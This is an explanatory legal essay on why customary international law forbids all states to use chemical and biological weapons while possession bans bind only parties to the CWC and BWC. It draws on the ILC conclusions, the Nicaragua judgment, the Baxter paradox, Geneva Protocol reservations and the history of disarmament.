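# Why bans on using chemical and biological weapons bind every state while bans on possessing them bind only treaty parties

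## How customary law binds states that never signed, and what each weapons treaty forbids

Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic substances such as chlorine or nerve agents. Biological weapons spread disease, or poison people with toxins that living things produce. Three treaties deal with them: the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but most international lawyers hold that customary international law, which is unwritten and binds states generally, forbids every state to use these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross took the same view in its 2005 study of customary law. Far fewer lawyers hold that customary law also forbids every state to develop or stockpile them.

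North Korea has never joined the CWC and has never admitted to having a chemical stockpile. South Korea's defence ministry estimates the North's stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tons, a figure it has not revised since 2006. Serbin (2025), in *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition*, a study from an American government laboratory, concludes that custom forbids North Korea to use chemical weapons in any circumstances. North Korea joined the Geneva Protocol in 1989, so a treaty already bars it from using gas in war, but on Serbin's reading custom also covers a poisoning in peacetime.

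The CWC's ban on stockpiling chemical weapons binds only its parties, the Geneva Protocol has no rule on stockpiles, and no general customary rule clearly prohibits them. North Korea, which is outside the CWC, is barred from stockpiling by a UN Security Council order directed specifically at it. On the common view, it could otherwise lawfully stockpile sarin, although using it would still be unlawful.

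### What turns practice into law

The standard guide to identifying customary rules is the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). It contains sixteen conclusions, with explanations, that the International Law Commission adopted that year after comments from governments. The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. The conclusions explain how to test whether a rule is customary, but do not list the customary rules. They rely largely on the case law of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states.

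A rule of customary law requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as legally required, permitted or forbidden. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*. Each element needs its own evidence. Governments everywhere roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this creates no rule because none thinks the law requires it. A belief that something ought to be law, without any practice behind it, doesn't create a rule either.

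State practice includes diplomatic protests, legislation, court decisions and conduct around treaties, as well as physical acts such as deploying a weapon. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, especially among the states that the rule most concerns. There is no minimum period, though some time must pass. Other states must also know of the practice, since the Commission could not see how confidential conduct would help to form a rule. A secret arsenal is therefore poor evidence for or against a custom until other states learn of it.

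A customary rule can survive violations. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that a state confirms a rule when it defends a breach by appealing to an exception within that rule. The Commission reasons the same way about a state that denies the violation. A government that gasses a town and denies it therefore weakens the ban less than one that claims a right to use gas.

Customary bans are hard to prove from state practice because a state that obeys a ban does nothing, and states do nothing for many reasons. Most states have never attacked anyone with gas, but most have also never possessed gas weapons. Under the United Nations commentary, inaction counts as practice only when the state consciously refrains from acting. The remaining dispute is usually over whether it refrained because it thought the law required it to. Similarly, a state's silence about what other states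 do can show acceptance only if it knew of the conduct, had the time and ability to respond, and faced circumstances that called for a response, usually because the conduct harmed its interests.

A treaty rule can match a customary one in three ways. The treaty may write down an existing custom, it may give definite form to a custom that was still emerging when negotiators drafted it, or states may later accept its rule as a general obligation. The Commission warns against concluding too readily that the third has happened. The ICJ set the conditions for it in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969: the provision must be capable of serving as a general rule of law, practice in line with it must be extensive and virtually uniform, and that practice must show that states recognise a legal duty. When a state follows the rule because it signed the treaty, its conduct is not evidence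 that it recognises a duty under customary law.

A state is exempt from a custom that binds other states if it is a *persistent objector*, meaning that it opposed the rule while the rule was forming and has kept opposing it since. The state must object clearly, make its objection known to other states, and repeat it whenever silence would suggest it had dropped the objection. The objector must prove that it meets these conditions. A state cannot exempt itself by first objecting after the rule exists, and a state that drops its objection becomes bound by the rule. The Commission left open how this exception relates to peremptory norms, the few rules that states may not depart from even by agreement.

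North Korea does not qualify as a persistent objector. Serbin reasons that it would have had to object steadily since at least the start of the CWC negotiations, and he finds no record that it did. Its state media have instead denounced alleged American and South Korean chemical weapons as violations of international law. Although this propaganda is weak evidence of a considered legal view, it is certainly not an objection to the ban. Some of it condemns possession as well as use, even though North Korea reportedly has a stockpile of its own.

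### The three treaties and their members

| | Geneva Protocol | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 17 June 1925 | 10 April 1972 | 13 January 1993 |
| Entered into force | 8 February 1928 | 26 March 1975 | 29 April 1997 |
| Acts forbidden | Use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods | Developing, producing, stockpiling, otherwise acquiring or retaining; transferring; helping others to acquire | Developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring and using; military preparations for use; helping others to do any of these |
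| Verification | None | No inspectorate; a party can complain to the Security Council | Annual declarations, inspections, investigations of alleged use |
| States parties | 146 in mid-2025 | Just under 190 in late 2025 | 193 in November 2026 |

The Geneva Protocol is the narrowest of the three treaties. It covers only war, and many states joined with reservations that kept their right to retaliate with the same kind of weapon. The CWC bans use in all circumstances and does not allow reservations. It defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so chlorine is lawful for treating water but not for filling a bomb.

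That definition would be hard to enforce without information about ordinary industry, so the CWC requires its members to supply it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, collects declarations every year. Its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers past activities, expected production at facilities for chemicals on Schedule 1 (the treaty's most tightly controlled list, which includes nerve agents), and expected activity at plants that handle chemicals on two other lists.

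In Article I of the BWC, parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, or weapons and equipment to deliver them. The article does not mention use. A British draft of 1969 had banned use, but the negotiators left the matter to the Geneva Protocol, and Article VIII of the BWC preserves the Protocol's obligations. This left some doubt about whether use was forbidden to a BWC party that had never joined the Protocol or had reserved the right to retaliate.

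Iran proposed adding "use" to the treaty's title and first article. The parties did not amend the text when they met in late 1996 for the Fourth Review Conference, which examined how the treaty was working. Their final declaration instead affirmed that any use of biological agents or toxins for other than peaceful purposes is "effectively" a violation of Article I. The reasoning is that nobody can use a germ weapon without first having one. The declaration carries legal weight because the parties' agreement on what their treaty means guides its interpretation. But it only interprets the BWC, so it does not bind states outside the treaty.

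Four states remain outside the CWC. Israel signed on 13 January 1993 but has not ratified, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, lists the same four. The convention still had 193 parties when its members met in The Hague on 23 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

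Absence from a treaty is weak evidence that a state rejects its rules. The four states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention have little else in common. Israel sent six observers to the members' 2024 conference and made a statement there. Egypt keeps in contact with the OPCW through its embassy, and North Korea does not answer the OPCW's letters. South Sudan announced in December 2017 that it had almost finished joining. AFP's *S. Sudan to join Chemical Weapons Convention* quoted a foreign ministry official as saying that the country had "no reason to sit on the fence". Nearly nine years later it still has not joined, and nothing suggests that this is because it wants to make nerve gas.

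### The Baxter paradox

Because so few states remain outside the CWC, it may be harder to prove that the whole treaty has become custom. *Professor Baxter's Legacy* (Thirlway, 2017) sets out the reasoning, which the American lawyer Richard Baxter presented in lectures in 1970. When a state joins a treaty and obeys it, its conduct shows only that it keeps its promises. Evidence that the rule binds everyone has to come from states that made no promise, and each new member leaves fewer of them.

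Baxter's premise came from the *North Sea* judgment. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had to accept a method of dividing the seabed that appeared in a 1958 convention it had not ratified. They cited other states that had used the method, but the ICJ gave no weight to its use by over half of them, because those states were parties to the convention or soon would be.

Thirlway thinks the difficulty is real but overstated. He argues that if treaty members are left out of the count, they should also be left out of the total, so that the test is what share of non-parties follow the rule. He suggests that 85 per cent might be enough. This is of limited help for the CWC, which has only four non-parties, so a single one with a stockpile lowers the share to 75 per cent. Thirlway would also count what states did before they joined and how members treat non-members, to whom they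 usually owe nothing under the treaty.

That last source of evidence depends on how the treaty defines the duty. Pobjie (2024), in *Baxter's Paradox and the Customary Prohibition of the Use of Force*, points out that it is unavailable for the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids members to use force against any state, member or not, so a member that refrains from attacking a non-member is only complying with the treaty. The same is true of the BWC and CWC. Their parties promise never to make or keep the weapons in any circumstances, so not having them shows only that a party is complying. The parties to the Geneva Protocol, however, agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". A party that refrained from gassing a non-party was doing more than the Protocol required. If it refrained because it thought the law required it, its restraint counts as evidence of a customary ban on use, a kind of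 evidence that the possession bans lack.

James Crawford, later a judge of the ICJ, proposed relaxing the premise by presuming *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required, when a treaty has very wide membership. Dissenting states could still exempt themselves through persistent objection. Thirlway finds this most plausible for humanitarian treaties, because states often stay out of them through inertia or politics, as South Sudan's case suggests. The United Nations commentary also treats near-universal membership as an important indication that a rule is customary, but gives weight to the attitude of non-parties too. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ went further and treated ratification of a treaty against the use of force as evidence of what the United States accepted as general law.

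Pobjie is more cautious about ratification, since a state that ratifies may intend only to accept a treaty duty. She gives more weight to statements, which most scholars now count as practice and in which a state can expressly call a rule customary. On this approach, a CWC party that destroys its stock adds almost nothing to custom unless it also declares that every state has a duty to do the same.

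The paradox disappears if the custom is older than the treaty, because writing a custom into a treaty does not end it. Thirlway knows of no dispute between states that has depended on the paradox. One could arise if a state gave notice and withdrew from the CWC, as the treaty allows. Custom would still forbid that state to use chemical weapons, but the state could start to build them unless the ban on possession had also become customary law.

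### Breach of treaty, breach of custom, and crime

News reports often describe all unlawful conduct with these weapons as a war crime, which runs together wrongs with different culprits and consequences.

A state breaches a treaty when it fails to do what it promised the other parties. A CWC member that does not file its annual declaration is in breach, even though customary law does not require one. Other alleged breaches are graver. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, the United Kingdom accused Russia of violating Article I of the CWC by using riot control agents against Ukrainian forces. Russia denies such charges. Because Russia is a party to the CWC, the United Kingdom could rely on the treaty and ask the OPCW to identify those responsible.

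That argument is not available against a non-party. North Korea has not joined the CWC, so a North Korean nerve gas attack on Seoul would breach custom, and in wartime the Geneva Protocol as well, but not the CWC. When an act violates both a treaty and custom, a court that cannot apply the treaty may still be able to apply custom. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ could not apply the UN Charter directly because the United States had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties when it accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the court decided the case on the customary ban on force instead. The state itself is responsible for either kind of breach, and must stop it and make reparation for the harm.

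Convicting a person of a crime requires a rule that makes individuals punishable, a court with jurisdiction, and proof of what the accused did and intended. Serbin therefore treats the responsibility of the North Korean state and the criminal liability of its officials as separate goals that need different institutions. The CWC also requires its parties to criminalize the forbidden acts in national law, so a private chemist who makes sarin can go to prison in most countries, though for a domestic offence rather than a war crime. The officer who ordered the attack on Seoul could face a war crimes charge if a court with jurisdiction ever had him in custody. The officer who only guarded the depot could not, because the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, criminalizes use but not storage.

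## The view that arsenals are limited only by consent

One explanation for why the two kinds of ban differ in reach is that using a weapon and possessing it fall under separate branches of international law. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern how belligerents fight, while disarmament law governs which weapons states may have and how many. On this view, the laws of war can bind a state that has signed no treaty, because they protect people from what that state does to them in war. The size and contents of its arsenal, however, are a matter of its sovereignty and can be limited only with its consent.

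Greenwood, in *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium*, an essay from the late 1990s, distinguishes the laws of war from disarmament by their aims. The laws of war are based on the assumption that states will fight and have a right to do so in self-defence. They are meant to preserve some humane values during the fighting, mainly by prohibiting suffering and destruction that bring no military benefit, without preventing a state from defending itself effectively. Disarmament is meant to make war less likely by reducing armaments, whether or not the weapons removed are crueller than those that remain. A treaty that scrapped half the world's tanks would be successful disarmament even though it would not reduce the suffering a tank shell causes.

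These aims affect who has to agree to a rule. When an army releases gas, it harms enemy soldiers, civilians and perhaps people in a neutral country downwind, and their protection would be worth little if it depended on whether the attacker had joined a treaty. The laws of war also apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war, so neither side has to give up a method that the other may lawfully use. A shell in a bunker has not yet hurt anyone, and its owner may be counting on it to repel an invasion. A rule that took the shell away while a hostile neighbour kept its own would weaken the owner's ability to defend itself. Defenders of the consent view conclude that a state should have to give up a weapon only if it agrees to, which it will usually do in exchange for the same promise from others.

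### Paragraph 269 of the Nicaragua judgment

The main judicial authority for this view is one sentence in paragraph 269 of the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the *Nicaragua* case. The left-wing Sandinistas came to power in Nicaragua in July 1979. The United States at first sent aid but ended it in April 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. It then supported the contras, rebels fighting the Sandinista government, and had Nicaraguan ports mined in early 1984. Nicaragua sued that April. The United States withdrew after the Court ruled that it could hear the case, so the judges had to look elsewhere for any justification it might have offered.

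The International Court of Justice has held that international law has no rules limiting "the level of armaments of a sovereign State" except those the state itself has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this is true of every state. It did so in a case where it found, by twelve votes to three, that by training, arming and financing the contras, the United States had broken its customary duty not to intervene in another state's affairs. The Court examined a list of complaints against Nicaragua that the US Congress had adopted in July 1985, including that Nicaragua had built up an army "beyond the needs of immediate self-defense". It declined to consider whether the army was too large.

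In the same judgment, however, the Court held that the United States had broken customary law by failing to give notice of the mines. It also found that the United States had encouraged breaches of the general principles of humanitarian law by giving the contras a manual that advised them to "neutralize" selected judges, police officers and other officials. With the treaties set aside, the Court found rules on how to fight but none limiting the size of an army, as the consent view predicts.

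Paragraph 269 still gives this view only narrow support. The United States had rested its legal case on self-defence, and neither side argued that the size of Nicaragua's army was itself unlawful, so the Court was answering a political complaint. It cited no state practice for its conclusion. The complaint concerned a conventional army, and "level" most naturally refers to quantity. The Court did not consider whether a general rule could forbid a particular kind of weapon, such as nerve gas. Even a finding that no such rule existed in 1986 would not prevent states from creating one later.

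The Court did not explain what "otherwise" covers, but it may include a unilateral promise. Earlier in the judgment, the Court asked whether Nicaragua had bound itself to hold free elections, and looked for any instrument with legal force, "whether unilateral or synallagmatic" (a promise by one state or a mutual bargain). It found only a political pledge, but saw nothing to prevent a state from limiting its own sovereignty in this way. *The core Concepts of International Disarmament Law*, a chapter in a guide to the subject, gives the example of the ICJ's 1974 decision to hold France to its president's statement that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

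On the chapter's reading, paragraph 269 makes disarmament primarily voluntary, because a state that joins the United Nations also accepts the Security Council's power to order measures against threats to peace. The Council's order to North Korea rests on that acceptance. This is weak consent, because accepting the Council's general powers by joining the UN is very different from agreeing to give up chemical weapons.

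Custom is the most important possible meaning of "otherwise", and the hardest to reconcile with the Court's wording. If "otherwise" includes ordinary custom, a general ban on possessing nerve gas could bind every state except persistent objectors, and paragraph 269 would not rule out some lawyers' claim that such a ban now exists. But the Court referred to rules accepted by "the State concerned". Read strictly, those words require each state's own agreement, so custom would not bind states on armaments as it usually does on other matters. The strict reading fits the wording better, though the Court gave no reason for treating armaments differently.

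### How general principles reach a weapon no treaty names

Greenwood argues that state practice has treated a weapon as lawful to use unless some rule prohibits it, which is much the same starting point as for possession. Unlike possession, however, use is subject to general principles of customary law that can prohibit it even when no treaty mentions the weapon. The ICJ applied these principles to nuclear weapons in 1996, although it found no specific ban on their use.

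The principle against unnecessary suffering goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which governments renounced explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They reasoned that the legitimate aim in war was to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers was enough to do so. An ordinary bullet could disable a man, so one that exploded inside him added only pain or certain death. The governments left heavier artillery shells alone because a single shell could disable several men or destroy equipment. The general rule, now part of customary law, appears in the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid belligerents to use weapons calculated to cause unnecessary suffering.

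To apply the principle, a lawyer asks how badly a weapon injures people, what military advantage it brings, and whether an available alternative would do the same job with less injury. Severe pain alone does not make a weapon unlawful. Using a gas that permanently injured soldiers would fail the test if ordinary shells would have stopped them just as well. The army using it could answer that gas reaches men sheltering from shells, and Greenwood accepts that a weapon has a military advantage if soldiers cannot take cover from it. He could not find any weapon introduced in the twentieth century that lawyers generally agree violates the principle. The principle is therefore a weak basis for an absolute ban on gas, and some of the weapons treaties it inspired forbid even uses that might have passed the test.

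The principle of distinction requires belligerents to tell fighters from civilians and to attack only fighters and other military targets. If nobody can aim a weapon well enough to do this, every use of it is unlawful. Greenwood thinks Germany's V1 and V2 missiles in the Second World War were probably such weapons. The related rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a military target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. These rules are a strong objection to using a contagious disease, which spreads from person to person whatever the attacker intended, but a weaker one to releasing gas over soldiers in an empty desert.

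The Martens clause first appeared in the preamble to a Hague convention of 1899. In its modern form, it provides that where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles drawn from custom, humanity and the public conscience. Some lawyers argue that this makes a weapon unlawful whenever its effects arouse widespread revulsion, which would give the ban on gas a universal basis. Greenwood rejects this because he finds no evidence that states have ever treated the use of a weapon as unlawful solely because of the clause. He reads it as a reminder that customary principles still apply where no treaty does. Even on his reading, a belligerent cannot defend a gas attack merely because it never signed a treaty on gas.

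None of these principles can be applied to a weapon in storage, because there is no injury to weigh against a military advantage, no target to classify as military or civilian, and no combatant or civilian to protect from an attack. A state may intend to use its stored sarin in a way that would violate all of these principles, but it does not violate them until it attacks.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the part of the laws of war that comes closest to regulating arsenals. It requires parties to review new weapons, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the duty already applies when a state is studying or developing a weapon. But the reviewers have to determine whether the law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. If it would, the government has a good reason not to buy the weapon, but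 Article 36 itself does not forbid the purchase.

### Treaties that ban use and possession together

The two branches are less separate in practice than this account implies, because a rule on use can belong to disarmament law. The CWC bans use and stockpiling in a single article, as do the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The legal scholar Rietiker, in *Part conclusions*, finds that the line between the rules for war and those for peacetime has blurred. *The core Concepts of International Disarmament Law* observes that every global disarmament treaty except the BWC explicitly bans use, and that most ban it in peacetime as well.

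Governments and humanitarian bodies mix the categories too. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its overview of weapons law, describes the BWC and CWC as extensions of the Geneva Protocol within humanitarian law. *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (De Vidts and Beruto, 2017) includes an opening address in which Italy's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament called the mine and cluster treaties "a new, fundamental chapter of international humanitarian law", then reported that Italy had destroyed all its cluster munitions. An opening address is weak evidence of a legal position, but there are much older examples of this mixing. Russia called the Hague conference of 1899 partly to restrain spending on new weapons, and the delegates discussed disarmament alongside the laws of war.

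Defenders of the consent view can accept all this. Greenwood sees no reason why a treaty should not serve both aims, and thinks that inspections make a ban far more effective than a prohibition on use alone. He still regards the CWC's inspected elimination of the weapons as arms control, not as part of the laws of war. One article can contain two promises that have different legal standing outside the treaty.

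The *Nicaragua* judgment offers some support for this reply. The Court observed that a state may accept a treaty rule partly because it wants the institutions that come with it. A government that gave up its chemical weapons because the CWC's inspectors would be checking its rivals has not thereby accepted a customary ban, which would have no inspectors.

A harder objection is that the consent view describes the difference without explaining it. It is circular to argue that limits on arsenals require consent because they belong to disarmament law, and that disarmament law requires consent because it deals with arsenals. Appealing to sovereignty does not remove the circularity, because sovereignty does not exempt everything a government does at home from international law. Two paragraphs before its statement on armaments, the Court noted that Nicaragua could not "with impunity violate human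 rights" merely because it had made no commitment to the Organization of American States. If states can accept general limits on how a government treats its own people, they could accept a general limit on possessing nerve gas, which threatens foreigners more directly.

In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2016), the ICJ judge rejected the premise that only consent limits arsenals. He traced *opinio juris* to human conscience, which he placed above the will of states. The case concerned nuclear disarmament, and the majority dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction.

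Greenwood himself doubts that principle alone determined which weapons states restricted. Medieval attempts to ban the crossbow arose partly because it let foot soldiers threaten mounted knights, and Britain later proposed banning submarines and naval mines, which endangered its surface fleet. Similar interests may have determined which acts states were willing to ban.

Defenders can answer that the right of self-defence gives states a reason to draw the line at possession. A state that obeys a use ban still has the weapon if its enemy breaks the rule, while a state that has destroyed its stock must trust its enemy to have done the same. This is a plausible reason for insisting on a treaty with inspections. But on this account, governments drew the line because they feared their enemies, and the separation between two branches of law is a result of that fear.

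## The view that states kept their stockpiles in order to retaliate

A second explanation of the gap between the two bans is that states kept gas as a precaution in case an enemy broke the ban on using it. They gave up *first use*, meaning that they promised not to be the first to use the weapon in a war. But they kept the means to retaliate in kind, so that an enemy considering a gas attack would expect one in return. A general ban on possession would have taken those means away, so states with arsenals had good reason to resist one.

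This view goes further than the claim that no state consented to disarm. It holds that *opinio juris* favoured possession. If the leading military powers openly stockpiled gas and claimed in formal legal documents a right to use it in retaliation, they were treating possession as lawful, even though they accepted that they must not start a gas war.

Victorious states also wrote bans on possessing chemical weapons into their treaties with defeated ones, which they would have had little need to do if they had believed the law already forbade every state to possess them. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 forbade Germany to make, import or possess chemical weapons, a prohibition that Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, calls one-sided. *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists later limits on Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy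 and Romania in the peace treaties of 1947, and on West Germany and Austria in the 1950s.

### The reservations to the Geneva Protocol

Many states that joined the Geneva Protocol attached a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of part of a treaty for the state making it. Kissinger (1970), a declassified paper from the Nixon administration, gives the number as 39 of the 84 parties at the time, including France, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union.

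The usual reservation had two clauses. The United Nations Treaty Series (1971) prints the version Israel used when it joined in 1969. Under the first clause, the Protocol bound Israel only towards other parties. SIPRI points out that this added nothing, because the Protocol's text already had that limit. Under the second clause, the Protocol would automatically stop binding Israel towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies' armed forces, failed to respect it.

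The second clause applied whether or not the state that used gas had joined the Protocol, and even if the victim was not the reserving state. If Germany had gassed Soviet troops in the Second World War, Britain's promise would have lapsed towards both Germany and its ally Italy for the rest of the war. Ordinary reprisals are narrower, because the law permits these otherwise unlawful acts only in response to an earlier breach, and they must be proportionate and aim at ending that breach. Read literally, the reservation allowed a state to respond to one gas shell with a whole campaign. SIPRI adds that even tear gas, which some governments considered lawful in war, might have set off this escalation.

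For the reserving states, the Protocol therefore amounted to a promise not to use gas first. The other parties were in a similar position. Zanders reads the Protocol as a contract that stops applying once a party breaks it, and SIPRI accepts that parties without reservations could rely on reciprocity against one another, within limits of humanity and proportion.

The standard wording of the reservations does not mention stockpiles. But a right to retaliate with gas is useless to a state that has no gas, and governments kept claiming that right for more than forty years. Mongolia and Nigeria did so in 1968, and Kuwait and Libya in 1971. It is reasonable to infer that the reserving states thought they could lawfully hold the weapon. The silence of the 45 parties without reservations is weaker evidence, since many of them had no gas and no plans to acquire any.

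SIPRI finds support for the use ban in the same text. The reserving states treated a gas attack by a non-party as a failure to respect the prohibition, which seems to presuppose that the prohibition bound non-parties too. That is a lot to infer from standard wording, because a state can promise to hold back until an enemy attacks without believing that the attack would be illegal. SIPRI's argument that custom had made the reservations largely obsolete is stronger. A reservation could suspend only the treaty. If a customary ban on use also existed, a reserving state still had to obey it and could retaliate only as far as the law of reprisals allowed.

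France withdrew its reservation in 1996 and Russia in 2001, and the United Kingdom withdrew the last part of its own in 2002. According to Zanders, most reserving states have now withdrawn theirs, to avoid contradicting the BWC and CWC. NTI, an American organisation that tracks these weapons, lists Algeria, Angola, Bahrain, Bangladesh and Cambodia among the states that still keep their reservations. All five have joined the CWC, which forbids them to retaliate with gas even if the Protocol allows it.

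### The arsenals behind the reservations

The United States had signed the Protocol but not ratified it when President Franklin Roosevelt declared in June 1943 that it would not use gas unless its enemies did so first, and promised full retaliation if they did. American factories made well over 100,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, and Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun. Neither country used these stocks in battle. Fear of retaliation was probably part of the reason, since German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. Gas was also awkward to use in fast-moving offensives.

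Armies used gas against people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, although it had joined the Protocol. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an American interagency study, also lists attacks in China between 1939 and 1942 and Egyptian attacks on Yemeni royalists in the 1960s. A general staff that studied these cases could easily conclude that keeping its own chemical weapons would protect it better than relying on other states' promises not to use theirs.

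Cold War arsenals were large. The United States once had more than 30,000 tonnes of chemical agents, according to The Vibes' *US completes destruction of its remaining chemical weapons* (2023), and Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes inherited from the Soviet Union.

Not every stockpile was part of a considered plan, though. For part of the time it had chemical and biological weapons, the United States probably kept them because nobody had decided to remove them. The American study of 1969 found that the country had run a chemical weapons programme since the First World War and a biological one since the Second without a fully developed national policy on either. President Richard Nixon said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that nobody had carried out a comprehensive review for over fifteen years and that the programmes lacked direction.

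On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons but kept the chemical stockpile. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program* describes the stockpile's purpose as deterring other countries from using theirs. He gave up biological weapons altogether. In his order, which the State Department has published as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, he renounced all methods of biological warfare, confined research to defence, and told the Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks.

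Nixon also sent the Geneva Protocol back to the Senate, but the Senate did not ratify it during his first term, according to historians at the State Department. His administration maintained that the Protocol did not cover tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Many other governments disagreed. The United States joined on 10 April 1975, according to *Geneva Protocol 1925*, a list of parties. Its reservation kept the right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones, as the Dutch reservation had in 1930.

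SIPRI reports that by the early 1970s the American government considered itself bound by a customary ban on use. It thus accepted that, even without a treaty, it could not lawfully start a gas war, but it claimed a right to fight one in reply and kept an arsenal to do so. This is very clear evidence of *opinio juris*, and it separates use from possession in the same way as the retaliation view.

### Egypt's condition for joining the CWC

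Egypt still treats the possession ban as something to accept in exchange for Israel's nuclear disarmament. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and it is the only state in the Middle East outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five of its members from having them.

The UN General Assembly's *Official Records* (2000) contain Egypt's and Israel's explanations of their positions on the CWC. Egypt's delegate sympathised with the treaty's aim but said that his country could not consider chemical weapons apart from biological and nuclear ones. He cited President Hosni Mubarak's 1990 proposal for a Middle East free of all three, with equal duties for every state. Israel's delegate replied that his country had signed the CWC to show its commitment to a world without chemical weapons, but had not ratified it because neighbours that had used such weapons had neither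 signed nor ratified it.

Egypt's 2010 speech *First Committee on Disarmament* called Israel's absence from the NPT "a significant obstacle" to Egypt's joining the CWC and BWC. Egypt (2022) proposed a regional treaty that would require nuclear disarmament and membership of both conventions together. Mamdouh, in *Egypt and the WMDFZ in the Middle East*, describes Egypt's refusal to sign the CWC or ratify either convention as leverage over Israel.

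Egypt's use of treaty membership as leverage is not quite the same as keeping weapons to retaliate. Egypt does not say that it has a chemical arsenal or that it would answer a nuclear attack with nerve gas, and NTI credits it only with defensive capabilities. Its position supports a broader security argument, that a government won't give up the option of a weapon while a rival keeps a worse one. Egypt also said in 2010 that it supported the objectives and principles of the conventions. It bargains over whether to accept the possession ban, and it does not offer in any of these statements to refrain from using gas in return for Israeli concessions.

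### Why the possessors agreed to disarm

Defenders of the retaliation view have a good explanation for why eight states agreed to destroy chemical weapons they could have kept for retaliation. A state needs gas to deter gas attacks only while its enemies may have some, so it can give up its own if they give up theirs at the same time and it can check that they have.

Customary law cannot provide those terms. Its rules form gradually, so no government can say when its rivals must start destroying their stocks. Customary law also provides no timetable or inspectors.

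The CWC supplied the declarations, destruction schedule and inspections that had been missing. A state had to declare its stocks within 30 days of joining. States with the most important categories of chemical weapon then had to destroy 1 per cent of them within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and the rest within ten, while OPCW inspectors watched. Because each percentage applied to a state's own stock, the Russian and American arsenals were supposed to shrink together, and neither country had to disarm first.

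A promise President George H. W. Bush made in May 1991 fits this reasoning closely. He announced that the United States would give up using chemical weapons, even in retaliation, but only once the CWC was in force.

The eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of agent and 417,833 items such as munitions and containers, according to *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, a chapter of an online course. The treaty's ten-year deadline for destroying them passed in April 2007, and the longest extension it allows ended in April 2012, but Russia finished only in 2017. The United States had by then committed to finishing by 30 September 2023, as Israel National News reported, and it destroyed its last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July of that year. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that day that all declared stocks had been destroyed. This covers only what states chose to declare, and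 hidden stocks are hard to detect.

Other things changed besides mutual inspection. The Cold War had ended, and the largest possessors could answer a gas attack with nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces. According to the course chapter, Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s sped up the negotiations, although on a simple version of the retaliation view it should have made other states keep their stocks. The most likely reason is that the major powers had come to care more about keeping chemical weapons from other governments like Iraq's than about keeping their own. This is still a security motive, but it favours a ban on possession.

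The explanation therefore accounts better for the past than for the present. Before the 1990s, a customary ban on possession could not easily have formed, because the states with the most at stake were openly relying on their arsenals. Today all parties to the CWC have given up the right to retaliate with gas, so they have no lawful purpose for a retaliatory stockpile.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

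Biological weapons are a counterexample, because the United States and France both renounced them without waiting for verified disarmament by their enemies. Until 1969 American military doctrine held that the biological stockpile, like the chemical one, was meant to deter an attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Nixon nevertheless gave it up unilaterally, more than two years before the BWC opened for signature. The BWC has no inspectors, yet most of the world joined it. France at first stayed out, but in 1972 it passed its own law against producing or possessing biological and toxin weapons, which SIPRI thought might be no less effective than the treaty.

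Defenders of the retaliation view can reply that biological weapons were poorly suited to retaliation. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread back to the army that released them, and both countries had nuclear weapons to use instead. But this reply could explain any outcome, because its defenders can say that whatever weapons a state kept were useful for retaliation and whatever it gave up were not. Nixon's decision partly answers this objection, because after the same review his government kept the chemical weapons that it considered useful as a deterrent. However, biological weapons also aroused a particular horror, and one case can't show how much that contributed to the decision.

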